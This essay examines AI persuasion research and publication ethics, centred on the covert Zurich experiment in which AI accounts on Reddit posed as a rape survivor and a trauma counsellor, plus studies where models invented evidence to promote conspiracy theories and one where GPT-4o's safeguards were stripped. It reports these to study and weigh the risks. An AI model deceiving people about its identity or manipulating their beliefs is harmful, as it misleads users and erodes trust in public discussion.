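Withholding prompts and code may protect people from later manipulation by others, but it doesn't help those the researchers have already manipulated. Some critics therefore want to examine how a team treated people before discussing how much it should publish. They believe researchers who test political persuasion on people who never agreed to take part should not be rewarded with a publication, however valuable the result.

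The moderators of Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, took this position in April 2025 after learning that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had spent four months secretly trying to change members' minds with AI-written comments. In *META*, the post that told members about the experiment, the CMV Mod Team (2025) called non-publication "a reasonable consequence" and warned that publishing would encourage other researchers to intrude on online communities. Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, so refusing to publish is one of the few penalties they are sure to notice. The penalty has to apply even to important results, because a team planning a covert experiment will nearly always expect its results to be important.

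Some of the harm fell on the forum as a whole. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Consent from each person who received a comment would not have addressed that harm, since everyone else reading the discussion relied on the same trust.

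The opposing case is that suppressing the results cannot undo any of this. The university's ethics commission told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that suppression was "not proportionate to the importance of the insights". The members have already been experimented on, and if the results disappear, nobody will benefit from them. Another team with the same question might repeat the experiment on new people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) condemns the study without reservation, but the coalition also thinks that companies are probably running many more such experiments with less oversight. If so, the public has more reason to want the results of the one it knows about.

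### What the Zurich team did

Members of Change My View award a "delta" to the writer of a reply that changes their mind. The forum has almost four million users, and its rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran AI accounts there without telling the members, the moderators or Reddit.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, an unsigned draft, describes three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post it was answering. The personalised version also received the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the writer's earlier posts. The third version was trained on past comments that had earned deltas. A researcher read every comment before it went online.

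The accounts often posed as people with relevant experience. One said he was a male survivor of statutory rape, another argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers later said in their defense that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

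The draft reports these results, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in the last column:

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0 | 13–25 |
| AI, generic | 16.8 | 12–23 |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0 | 5–14 |
| Human users | 2.7 | 2–3 |

The researchers conclude that the AI was between three and six times as persuasive as people. They commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded every post that its writer later deleted. People who enjoyed a discussion may have been more likely both to leave their post up and to award a delta, which would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The human figure also includes users who put little effort into their replies. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments,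 and the personalised version still outscored 99 per cent of them. A delta records only what someone was willing to say on the forum that day, and the team did not report whether any of the new opinions lasted.

The personalised version did only 1.2 points better than the generic one, a difference well within the margin of error. Guessing members' ethnicity and politics caused much of the outrage, but it had no added effect that the experiment could reliably detect. If a committee had made the team drop the profiling, the study would not have tested personalisation, but it could still have produced its main finding about AI and human persuasion.

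The researchers also wrote that no user had ever voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The moderators' list supports this, since it names only 13 accounts that were still active, out of more than 30.

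### Advice the team could ignore

An ethics committee at the university reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarisation. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The university told Retraction Watch that such advice is not legally binding (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025). The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

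The usual label, "the University of Zurich experiment", needs some qualification. The university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that none of its researchers or students worked on it while it was running. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports this, along with the university's conclusion that the researchers are responsible. The university still gave the lead researcher a formal warning. If its account is right, a university committee reviewed an experiment that the university no longer oversaw when the first comment was posted.

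The researchers finished posting before they contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators asked them not to publish, but they refused. The moderators then complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The ethics commission said it had no legal power to do so, but promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. On 26 April, the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment.

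Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the team, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. By 29 April, the university had said that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. They apologised to the forum and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

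That was a generous description of a decision made under heavy pressure. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) reports that one of the researchers wrote to a colleague that same week that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. The case is therefore a weak precedent for refusing publication when participants have not consented. No journal had to rule on the paper, and the one official body that gave an opinion thought it would be wrong to suppress it.

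### What became public anyway

The decision not to publish kept very little secret. The researchers closed public access to their draft by 30 April, but Retraction Watch had already downloaded a copy and linked to that instead. The draft contains the main results and an outline of how the system worked, so it gives an imitator a fair description of the method. It lacks the full data and analysis that other scientists would need to check the results, and The Atlantic concluded that their accuracy would probably never be fully assessed.

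The moderators locked the comments but left them up for members to read, and Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

That number differs from the researchers' count of 1,061 posts they had commented on and from The Decoder's total of 1,783 comments. The figures probably differ because the researchers wrote their draft during the experiment and counted posts on one forum, while the archive covers comments in five Reddit communities. The highest figure may include comments that disappeared before anyone could archive them. Follow-up replies cannot explain much of the gap, because the archived comments come from 1,515 separate discussions, barely more than one comment in each.

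Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments. According to its labels, the accounts claimed an identity, such as a job, an ethnic background or a painful experience, in 42.9 per cent of comments. The invented rape survivor was an extreme example of something the accounts did routinely. They appealed to personal experience in 64.7 per cent of comments and to outside sources, such as studies or laws, in 74.8 per cent. They claimed formal credentials in only 3.9 per cent.

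The labels are less convincing on other points. One marks 46.1 per cent of comments, some of them also in the first group, as targeting the identity of the person addressed, but one of the published examples only mentions teenagers. The abstract singles out confirmation bias as one of the most common mental shortcuts that the comments exploited, but in the detailed counts that bias comes fifth out of eight, at 24.4 per cent. The most common, at 43.8 per cent, was the availability heuristic, which means judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind.

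Jaidka and Ahmed also conclude that the AI accounts argued very differently from people, with more appeals to authority and more open disagreement. But their figures for people come from earlier studies of the forum, not from human replies in the same discussions. Some form of disagreement appeared in 93.3 per cent of the AI comments, which is unsurprising on a forum where every direct reply must challenge the original post.

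The archive does not record which version of the system wrote which comment, so it cannot show whether personalisation worked. It is better evidence of how the accounts deceived people than of how much they persuaded them. Jaidka and Ahmed used it to examine the deception without studying the members themselves, analysing only the comments the system wrote.

### When researchers may do without consent

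Few research ethicists think a study always needs consent in advance. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out the usual conditions for an exception. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. As soon as possible afterwards, the researchers must tell participants what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that research inside a community needs permission from whoever looks after it, as it would in a school, and thinks the Reddit moderators should have had that role.

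The Zurich experiment probably failed the first condition once an account pretended to be a trauma counsellor, though Hurst concedes that a committee might not have foreseen this. The second condition is harder to judge. The moderators pointed to OpenAI's persuasion test, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. The Zurich team was right that ratings from such a test don't show how persuasion works in a real setting, but studying that did not require accounts to pose as rape survivors.

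The Zurich team could have asked permission, although that would have meant a different study. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a chatbot experiment that 893 Reddit users agreed to join and the moderators of seven communities approved. The Change My View moderators say they would have refused the Zurich team permission. A drawback of Hurst's rule is that a forum can block research into its own weaknesses, and the forums most worried about manipulation may be the least willing to have it tested on them.

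The final condition, telling people and letting them withdraw, went badly, partly for reasons that were not the researchers' fault. The moderators waited almost six weeks to inform members because they wanted the university to answer their complaint first. When the researchers then gave up the whole dataset, they also took the decision away from any members who would have preferred the results published.

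Other researchers have since published a covert experiment on Reddit. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) had ethics approval for *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* but did not ask users for informed consent. Starting in April 2025, the month of the Zurich scandal, they used two accounts, one that looked human and one that was openly a bot, to give Reddit users small awards. They chose at random whether the message praised a user's logic, empathy or integrity or said that the user had won a lottery, so the compliments were not sincere. They avoided politics and other sensitive topics and found no sign that the awards made people more active.

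An undeserved compliment is a small risk, and a blanket ban on publishing without consent would have kept a reassuring result from readers in exchange for very little protection. But communities sometimes object to much less than manipulation. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after extensive complaints, and apologised for the distress it had caused the community. If protests decide which papers are retracted, the outcome may depend more on how well organised the community is than on what the researchers did.

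### Dangerous results and wrongly obtained results

Arguments about the Zurich study often mix two reasons for withholding research. One is that the result is dangerous, and the other is that the experiment should not have been run. Either can apply without the other, so a result can be too dangerous to publish even if everyone involved consented. The researchers themselves warned that others could use such systems to interfere in elections. If that is the worry, the sensible response is to publish the persuasion rates and withhold the system, and secrecy will become less necessary as other people learn to build the same thing. The moderators objected to how the team had treated members, and neither hiding the prompts nor waiting addresses that objection.

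The two questions also differ in who can settle them. Members of Change My View could have forgiven the researchers and allowed them to use the data, but they could not have accepted the risk for voters whom someone might later manipulate with the same method.

A journal or university that wants to punish misconduct could deny researchers the reward for their work without losing the findings. An independent group could check the data, ask the people concerned whether they object, and release the results without crediting the original team. This would discourage academics who need publications, but it would do less to discourage someone who only wanted the finding to be known. The moderators might also reasonably say that releasing the results still gives the next team a reason to try.

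In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, gave critics grounds for both kinds of complaint. He had trained a freely available language model on millions of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for hateful and extremist content. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the board without revealing that it was a machine, and he published its weights on Hugging Face and the code on GitHub.

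More than 300 technology experts signed a petition condemning Kilcher's conduct in deploying the model on 4chan. Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled it because of the harm it might do, which would have been a reason to act even if Kilcher had never used it on 4chan. Disabling the model did nothing for the people who had already argued with it. A journal would have had even less influence, because Kilcher had already shown the project to the public in a video.

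Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had run a different kind of covert test in October 2019. The US government was collecting public comments online about a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. Weiss used a version of GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments and a program to submit them. They made up more than half of the comments the website received. In a separate survey, people who tried to tell his comments from real ones did no better than guessing. Weiss told the agency which comments were his so that it could discard them, and published the study that December.

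Neither the officials nor the Idahoans who had sent in real comments had agreed to the test, and a decision about people's health insurance was at stake. But Weiss could undo most of the harm, because the agency only had to delete the fake comments before it weighed the rest. The Zurich team had no similar way to undo the harm to someone who had confided in an invented survivor. The agency was also the obvious organisation for Weiss to warn, because it could change how its website accepted comments. Anyone with a similar model could have copied the test, but the agency needed to know that most of what looked like public opinion on its website had come from one student.

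## How much political harm could a published method do?

The Zurich researchers had finished deceiving people before anyone discussed publication, but the harm that others might do with a published method lies in the future. Both sides of the disclosure dispute therefore have to estimate it, and their different estimates explain much of their disagreement. If a published chatbot design could swing a national election, keeping it secret would be worth some loss of replication and outside scrutiny. But if the design would only win a campaign a few hundred votes that it could have won by knocking on doors, the harm to science from secrecy would probably outweigh the benefit to voters.

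One way to estimate the harm is to multiply four numbers: how many operators would use the method only because someone published it, how many people each operator reaches, how far an average person's opinion moves, and how much of that movement lasts until polling day. If any of these is close to zero, so is the harm. Researchers have measured the movement in opinion many times, mostly with paid volunteers, but they know much less about how many people operators reach.

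### Training a small model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model instructed to change their mind, for nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. The researchers compared these people with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement rose by 10 points relative to the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

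In one experiment, researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the model scored highest. This raised the shift in opinion from about 6 points to about 9 for a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

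Hackenburg says in a University of Oxford announcement that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to match huge proprietary ones, but this is imprecise. The team fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, with no reliable effect. The gain came from the scoring model, a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service. Anyone who copied the set-up exactly would have to send every turn of every conversation to OpenAI, which could notice and close the account. A propagandist could instead train a scoring model from downloadable weights, but the experiments do not show how well that would work.

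Hackenburg and colleagues printed their prompts in a supplement and say that all their code and replication materials are on GitHub, but they do not say whether these include the trained models. They could hardly have published the scoring model, because OpenAI keeps the weights of models that customers train through its service. They could have published the fine-tuned Llama weights, but those models were no more persuasive than the ordinary ones. An imitator would find it hardest to replace the record of tens of thousands of conversations and how far each one shifted the participant's views, because collecting it again would mean paying that many people.

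Someone without the scoring model could get much of the same benefit from a written instruction. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points because of changes OpenAI had made for its own reasons. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. The published training method would therefore help a propagandist about as much as a good prompt or an ordinary product update. On commercial models, which were already persuasive, its effect averaged only 0.6 points.

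The more persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Choosing replies with the scoring model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 points. The team estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and that nearly a third of its claims would be inaccurate. Another model checked the claims, but its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

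The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate lying, but voters would still end up with false beliefs as well as changed opinions.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change remained. A propagandist who reached voters a month before an election could expect to lose more than half of the benefit by polling day.

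### Chatbots against champion debaters

A point or two of extra persuasiveness would matter more if human campaigners could not match it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with people in 18,978 conversations. The people included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

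| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

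The AI lost its lead when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. When limited to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The researchers attribute its advantage to the amount of information it can deliver, which fits the 2025 finding about facts.

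The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot separate their effects. Length may matter less than it seems. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories, telling a model to be brief halved its word count without detectably making it less persuasive. Telling it to persuade without evidence reduced its persuasiveness much more.

The tie with the debaters is still good news for places where long replies would look odd, such as a forum where people write two or three sentences. But nobody could afford to have hundreds of champion debaters arguing in local forums all day, and a model that equals them can do it cheaply. The experiment also compares persuaders who already have someone's attention, so it doesn't show which would be better at getting it.

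In a separate test, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. This is evidence against the suspicion that participants only report changing their minds to please the researchers, although donating to a popular charity is very different from changing a vote.

### Conspiracy theories and the instruction to be accurate

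A published persuasion method would favour honest campaigners if false claims were much harder to defend than true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. In most of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

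| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy beliefs as at reducing them, and people rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. Arguing against a theory was more effective only at producing the largest changes in belief. With safeguards removed, it moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for arguing in favour.

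Instructing the model to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the harmful effect and left the debunking effect almost intact. In 15 per cent of conversations, the model no longer argued for the theory, and in many of these it ended up arguing against it once it began listing true facts. In the rest, it was less convincing but still somewhat persuasive because it picked out true statements that pointed to a false conclusion. A fact-checker who examined those statements individually would find little wrong with them.

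Only a company that wants its chatbot to be honest will add such an instruction. Safeguards trained into the model are harder for a propagandist to avoid. When instructed to promote the theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against it in most conversations, and belief in it fell by 14 points. But the propagandist could choose another model, since Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same instructions at least 88 per cent of the time.

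These results also show that publishing one operational part of a method, the way to remove a model's safeguards, may add little harm. Before the experiment, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety organisation, had stripped the safeguards from a copy of GPT-4o. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, attempting it in 97 per cent of conversations. The same technique would be more useful to a propagandist on a model with stronger safeguards, such as GPT-5.2. Costello and colleagues put their exact prompts in a supplement and let anyone browse the conversations online.

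After the experiment, a second AI told participants which claims were false, and their belief fell below its starting level. Harm is less serious if a correction can undo it, but these researchers knew exactly who had heard which falsehood and could correct it within minutes. An election authority that uncovers a covert campaign after three weeks does not have that information.

In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who said they would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. People who privately come to believe a conspiracy theory may hesitate to repeat it, which would slow its spread.

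### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

All these participants had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen, or at least asked them to name. Political campaigns can rarely get people to do that. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

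The quiet arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions differ, so the quiet effect was about a thirtieth of a typical difference between people. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the two effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. With 3,160 people in three groups, an effect as small as that of the quiet arguments is hard to distinguish from zero.

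Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Part of the tenfold gap between the effects of the open conversation and eight weeks of quiet argument may come from timing, since the open conversation took place at the end and its effect had less time to fade. But if it faded as much in a month as the effects in the 2025 experiments did, it would still be about four times as large as the effect of the quiet argument.

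The simplest explanation for the quiet chatbot's weak effect is that someone asking for recipes and help with emails may hardly ever mention economic policy, while an openly persuasive conversation makes people think about one subject for several minutes. Secrecy does not seem to be the cause. Openness is no great handicap either, since *Just the Facts* found that warning people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce the AI's effect.

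The experiment covers one policy, and its result reflects both how often the subject came up and how well the chatbot argued. A chatbot that tilted its answers on every political subject, or whose users asked it who to vote for in the week before an election, might have a larger effect. A company that shifted tens of millions of users by 1 point could also decide a close race. That would be a stronger reason to watch the companies that run popular chatbots than to worry about a stranger who copies a method from a paper, because the stranger would also have to persuade people to use a new chatbot every day for two months.

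Political opponents would make manipulation harder still by warning people that the chatbot was biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and participants argued back more. The chatbot was telling the truth, so the same tactic would also help a politician weaken accurate corrections that supporters were starting to hear.

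### Reaching people

The idea that propagandists find it harder to reach an audience than to write for one is older than these experiments. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on 4chan for anyone to download. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, responded with an essay asking whether to expect a tidal wave of disinformation. They did not expect one, arguing that false text was already cheap to produce and that the bottleneck was distributing it to people who would take notice.

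If they are right, a published method for writing better propaganda solves a problem that propagandists did not really have. But their argument fits articles and posts better than conversations. One person can write a false story that a million people read, but holding a million nine-minute conversations took a huge number of canvassers until language models removed the need for that labour.

The saving looks modest once a campaign has paid to reach people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, against $100 by traditional methods. That is a reduction of between a quarter and a half, far less than the fall in the cost of the words themselves. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, considers persuasiveness the easy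 part and attention the difficult one. (He gives the number of people in the 2025 experiments as just over 42,000. The larger figure adds up three studies, and some people may have taken part in more than one.)

Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that campaigns were trying chatbot conversations with voters by text message. Tadepalli (2026) draws on that report in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and writes that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 per cent kept texting for an hour or more.

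If a campaign texts 100,000 voters and gets the same response rate, it will have 1,700 conversations. If each worked as well as the open conversation in Kalla's experiment, support for the policy would rise by 21 percentage points among those 1,700 people, a net gain of 357. Applying the experimental result to everyone on the list would predict a gain of 21,000.

Even 357 is probably too high for a contest between well-known politicians. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, describes an experiment in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in earlier elections, but well below the usual result for policies. The chatbots had more effect in Canada and Poland. But in a referendum on a town's tram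 line, voters may have weaker opinions and a few hundred votes could decide the result.

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the midterm results and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, yet polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence because polls go wrong for many reasons, the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements, and an advertisement made with AI has little in common with a long conversation. The reply rate is more informative because it measures the step at which most attempts fail, although it comes from a single campaign.

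### Influence operations that companies have caught

Covert operators have to find an audience without asking for volunteers, and the ones that AI companies have described mostly failed. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts from 1 to 6. Tadepalli notes that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A Chinese operation that OpenAI described in June 2025 did this too. OpenAI generally saw no sign that using AI had won such operations more engagement.

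In April 2025, Anthropic described a more sophisticated case, in which a commercial operator used Anthropic's Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral. The operator seemed to want a lasting presence in political discussions more than a large audience for any one message.

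These reports partly support Kapoor and Narayanan. A company can describe only the operations it catches on its own service, which leaves out anyone running a downloaded model such as the leaked LLaMA. The reports also measure success by likes, shares and press coverage. Those measures suit a false story meant to spread, but they would miss an operation that shifted the tone of a small group's discussions.

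The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts opposing export controls and arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Together, these accounts might make a legislator's staff think the public is angry about export controls, even if, as Tadepalli suspects, no anonymous account with a slick one-liner has ever changed anybody's mind.

### Faked agreement

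In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Daniel Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned with false impressions of public opinion. They define a swarm as a set of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities and memories, join real communities, coordinate with each other and adapt to the responses they get. The accounts can influence people without winning an argument, because people judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think. Someone who sees 40 apparently unconnected neighbours oppose a new tram line may start to doubt it, or may keep quiet about supporting it.

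One-to-one experiments cannot detect this effect, because each participant talks to a single partner. The closest test was in the 2025 experiments, where some models were instructed to stress that other people agreed with the position. The instruction to use facts worked better than this and every other strategy. But a listener can discount a chatbot's claim that many people agree, whereas forty separate voices look like evidence that they do.

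Faked agreement would also avoid two obstacles seen in the other experiments. The people whom Costello and colleagues' models persuaded were reluctant to post what they now believed, but a swarm can do its own posting. Faked agreement also needs little distribution in some places. When Max Weiss sent machine-written comments to the Idaho Medicaid consultation, the officials running it were already obliged to read them. Westwood calculated that a few dozen fake respondents could change which candidate appeared to lead a national poll, and news organisations would then have spread the result for free. In both cases, the operator can distort what officials or the public believe about public opinion without changing any voter's mind.

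Schroeder and colleagues warn of political harm but do not measure it. Fake accounts still have to get past a platform's checks, and long-standing members of a small forum may notice 40 newcomers who all oppose trams. Neither Olejnik's simulation nor CounterCloud tested how real people respond to large numbers of fake users.

Researchers could test this with consenting participants by recruiting several hundred people to a closed forum, telling them that some members might be artificial, and varying the share of AI accounts between discussions. If opinions changed only when most of the accounts were fake, the risk to large platforms would be small, since an operator could seldom achieve that in a busy discussion. But on a small forum where 30 people do most of the writing, an operator could outnumber them in an afternoon by generating short, dull, plausible comments. A published method for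 generating such comments might do more damage there than a chatbot that can beat a champion debater.

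## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

A paper on generating dull, plausible forum comments can reach a forum's moderators as well as an operator who wants to flood it. The decision to publish therefore depends on how much the paper may help defenders as well as on its possible harm. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors that determine which side gains more. They borrowed the idea of an offence-defence balance from international relations, where scholars ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun makes attack or defence easier, and applied it to knowledge.

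The comparison between help to attackers and help to defenders covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories. A paper could therefore help attackers slightly more than defenders and still deserve publication.

### What each side gains

Publication helps attackers little if they would have gained the knowledge anyway, by working out the method themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Publication also helps attackers little if they can't apply the knowledge. Their ability to apply it depends on whether they read research, how much of the method the publication contains, and whether they can use defensive knowledge for their own purposes, as an attacker could with Grover's detector.

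Publication can also help defenders by giving them an idea for a defence or alerting them to a danger. The alert helps little if they already know about the danger. In 2026, few election officials need a paper to learn that chatbots can write propaganda, but many pollsters may not have known that a few dozen fake respondents could change the apparent leader in a national poll.

Shevlane and Dafoe add three questions about the defence itself:

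- **Who will work on it?** The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work they draw on, contrasts open-source software with a minefield. Strangers who read the software's code may repair it, but an army that publishes a map of its mines learns almost nothing from outsiders.
- **Can it work?** A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the whole system operates. Sometimes detecting an attack is enough to stop it.
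- **What does it cost to spread?** A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once. A defence that millions of people have to adopt one by one takes much longer.

Shevlane and Dafoe think large platforms are the defenders most likely to discover a method without help, because these platforms employ many AI researchers. This lowers the defensive value of publishing the method. But small election offices and the volunteers who moderate a town's forum have no research department, so they are more likely to learn something from a publication, if it reaches them in a form they can use.

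### The Goldilocks zone

A publication most helps attackers who can use its method but could not have invented it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone".

Which attackers benefit from publication depends on what researchers release. If only a handful of scientists could have had the idea, even very capable attackers benefit from reading about it. If the release includes code that runs the attack at the press of a button, people with almost no skill benefit too. Releasing model weights also helps attackers with less money.

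A government's disinformation agency can hire programmers and buy computing time, so it would gain mostly from any original idea in a paper. A local campaign consultant would gain more from the code. Withholding the code therefore gives some protection against the consultant but very little against the agency, which is often the one people worry about.

### Software patches and social habits

Nearly every factor favours publishing software flaws. A patch is quick to write and distribute, and it removes the flaw completely. Attackers may well find the same flaws on their own, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make.

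In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. With nuclear weapons, there is hardly any defence to improve, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

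They think AI misuse often resembles the master keys more than the software flaws, because AI systems can take a person's place in ordinary social life. Criminals have faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to give up. Similarly, readers of a town forum assume that other members are their neighbours. If they distrusted every comment to avoid being fooled by fake ones, they would also learn nothing from the genuine ones.

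Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods even though unaffected replacement standards already existed. Voters have no similar replacement for the habits they use to decide what to trust.

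### Three defences that companies could deploy

The closest thing to a software patch for persuasive chatbots is an instruction to be accurate, which a company can add for every user in an afternoon. When Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o this instruction, the share of false claims it made in support of conspiracy theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. In conversations where it still argued for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its usual persuasive effect. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave the instruction out, and the researchers, who call it a proof of concept, do not expect it to stop a determined attacker.

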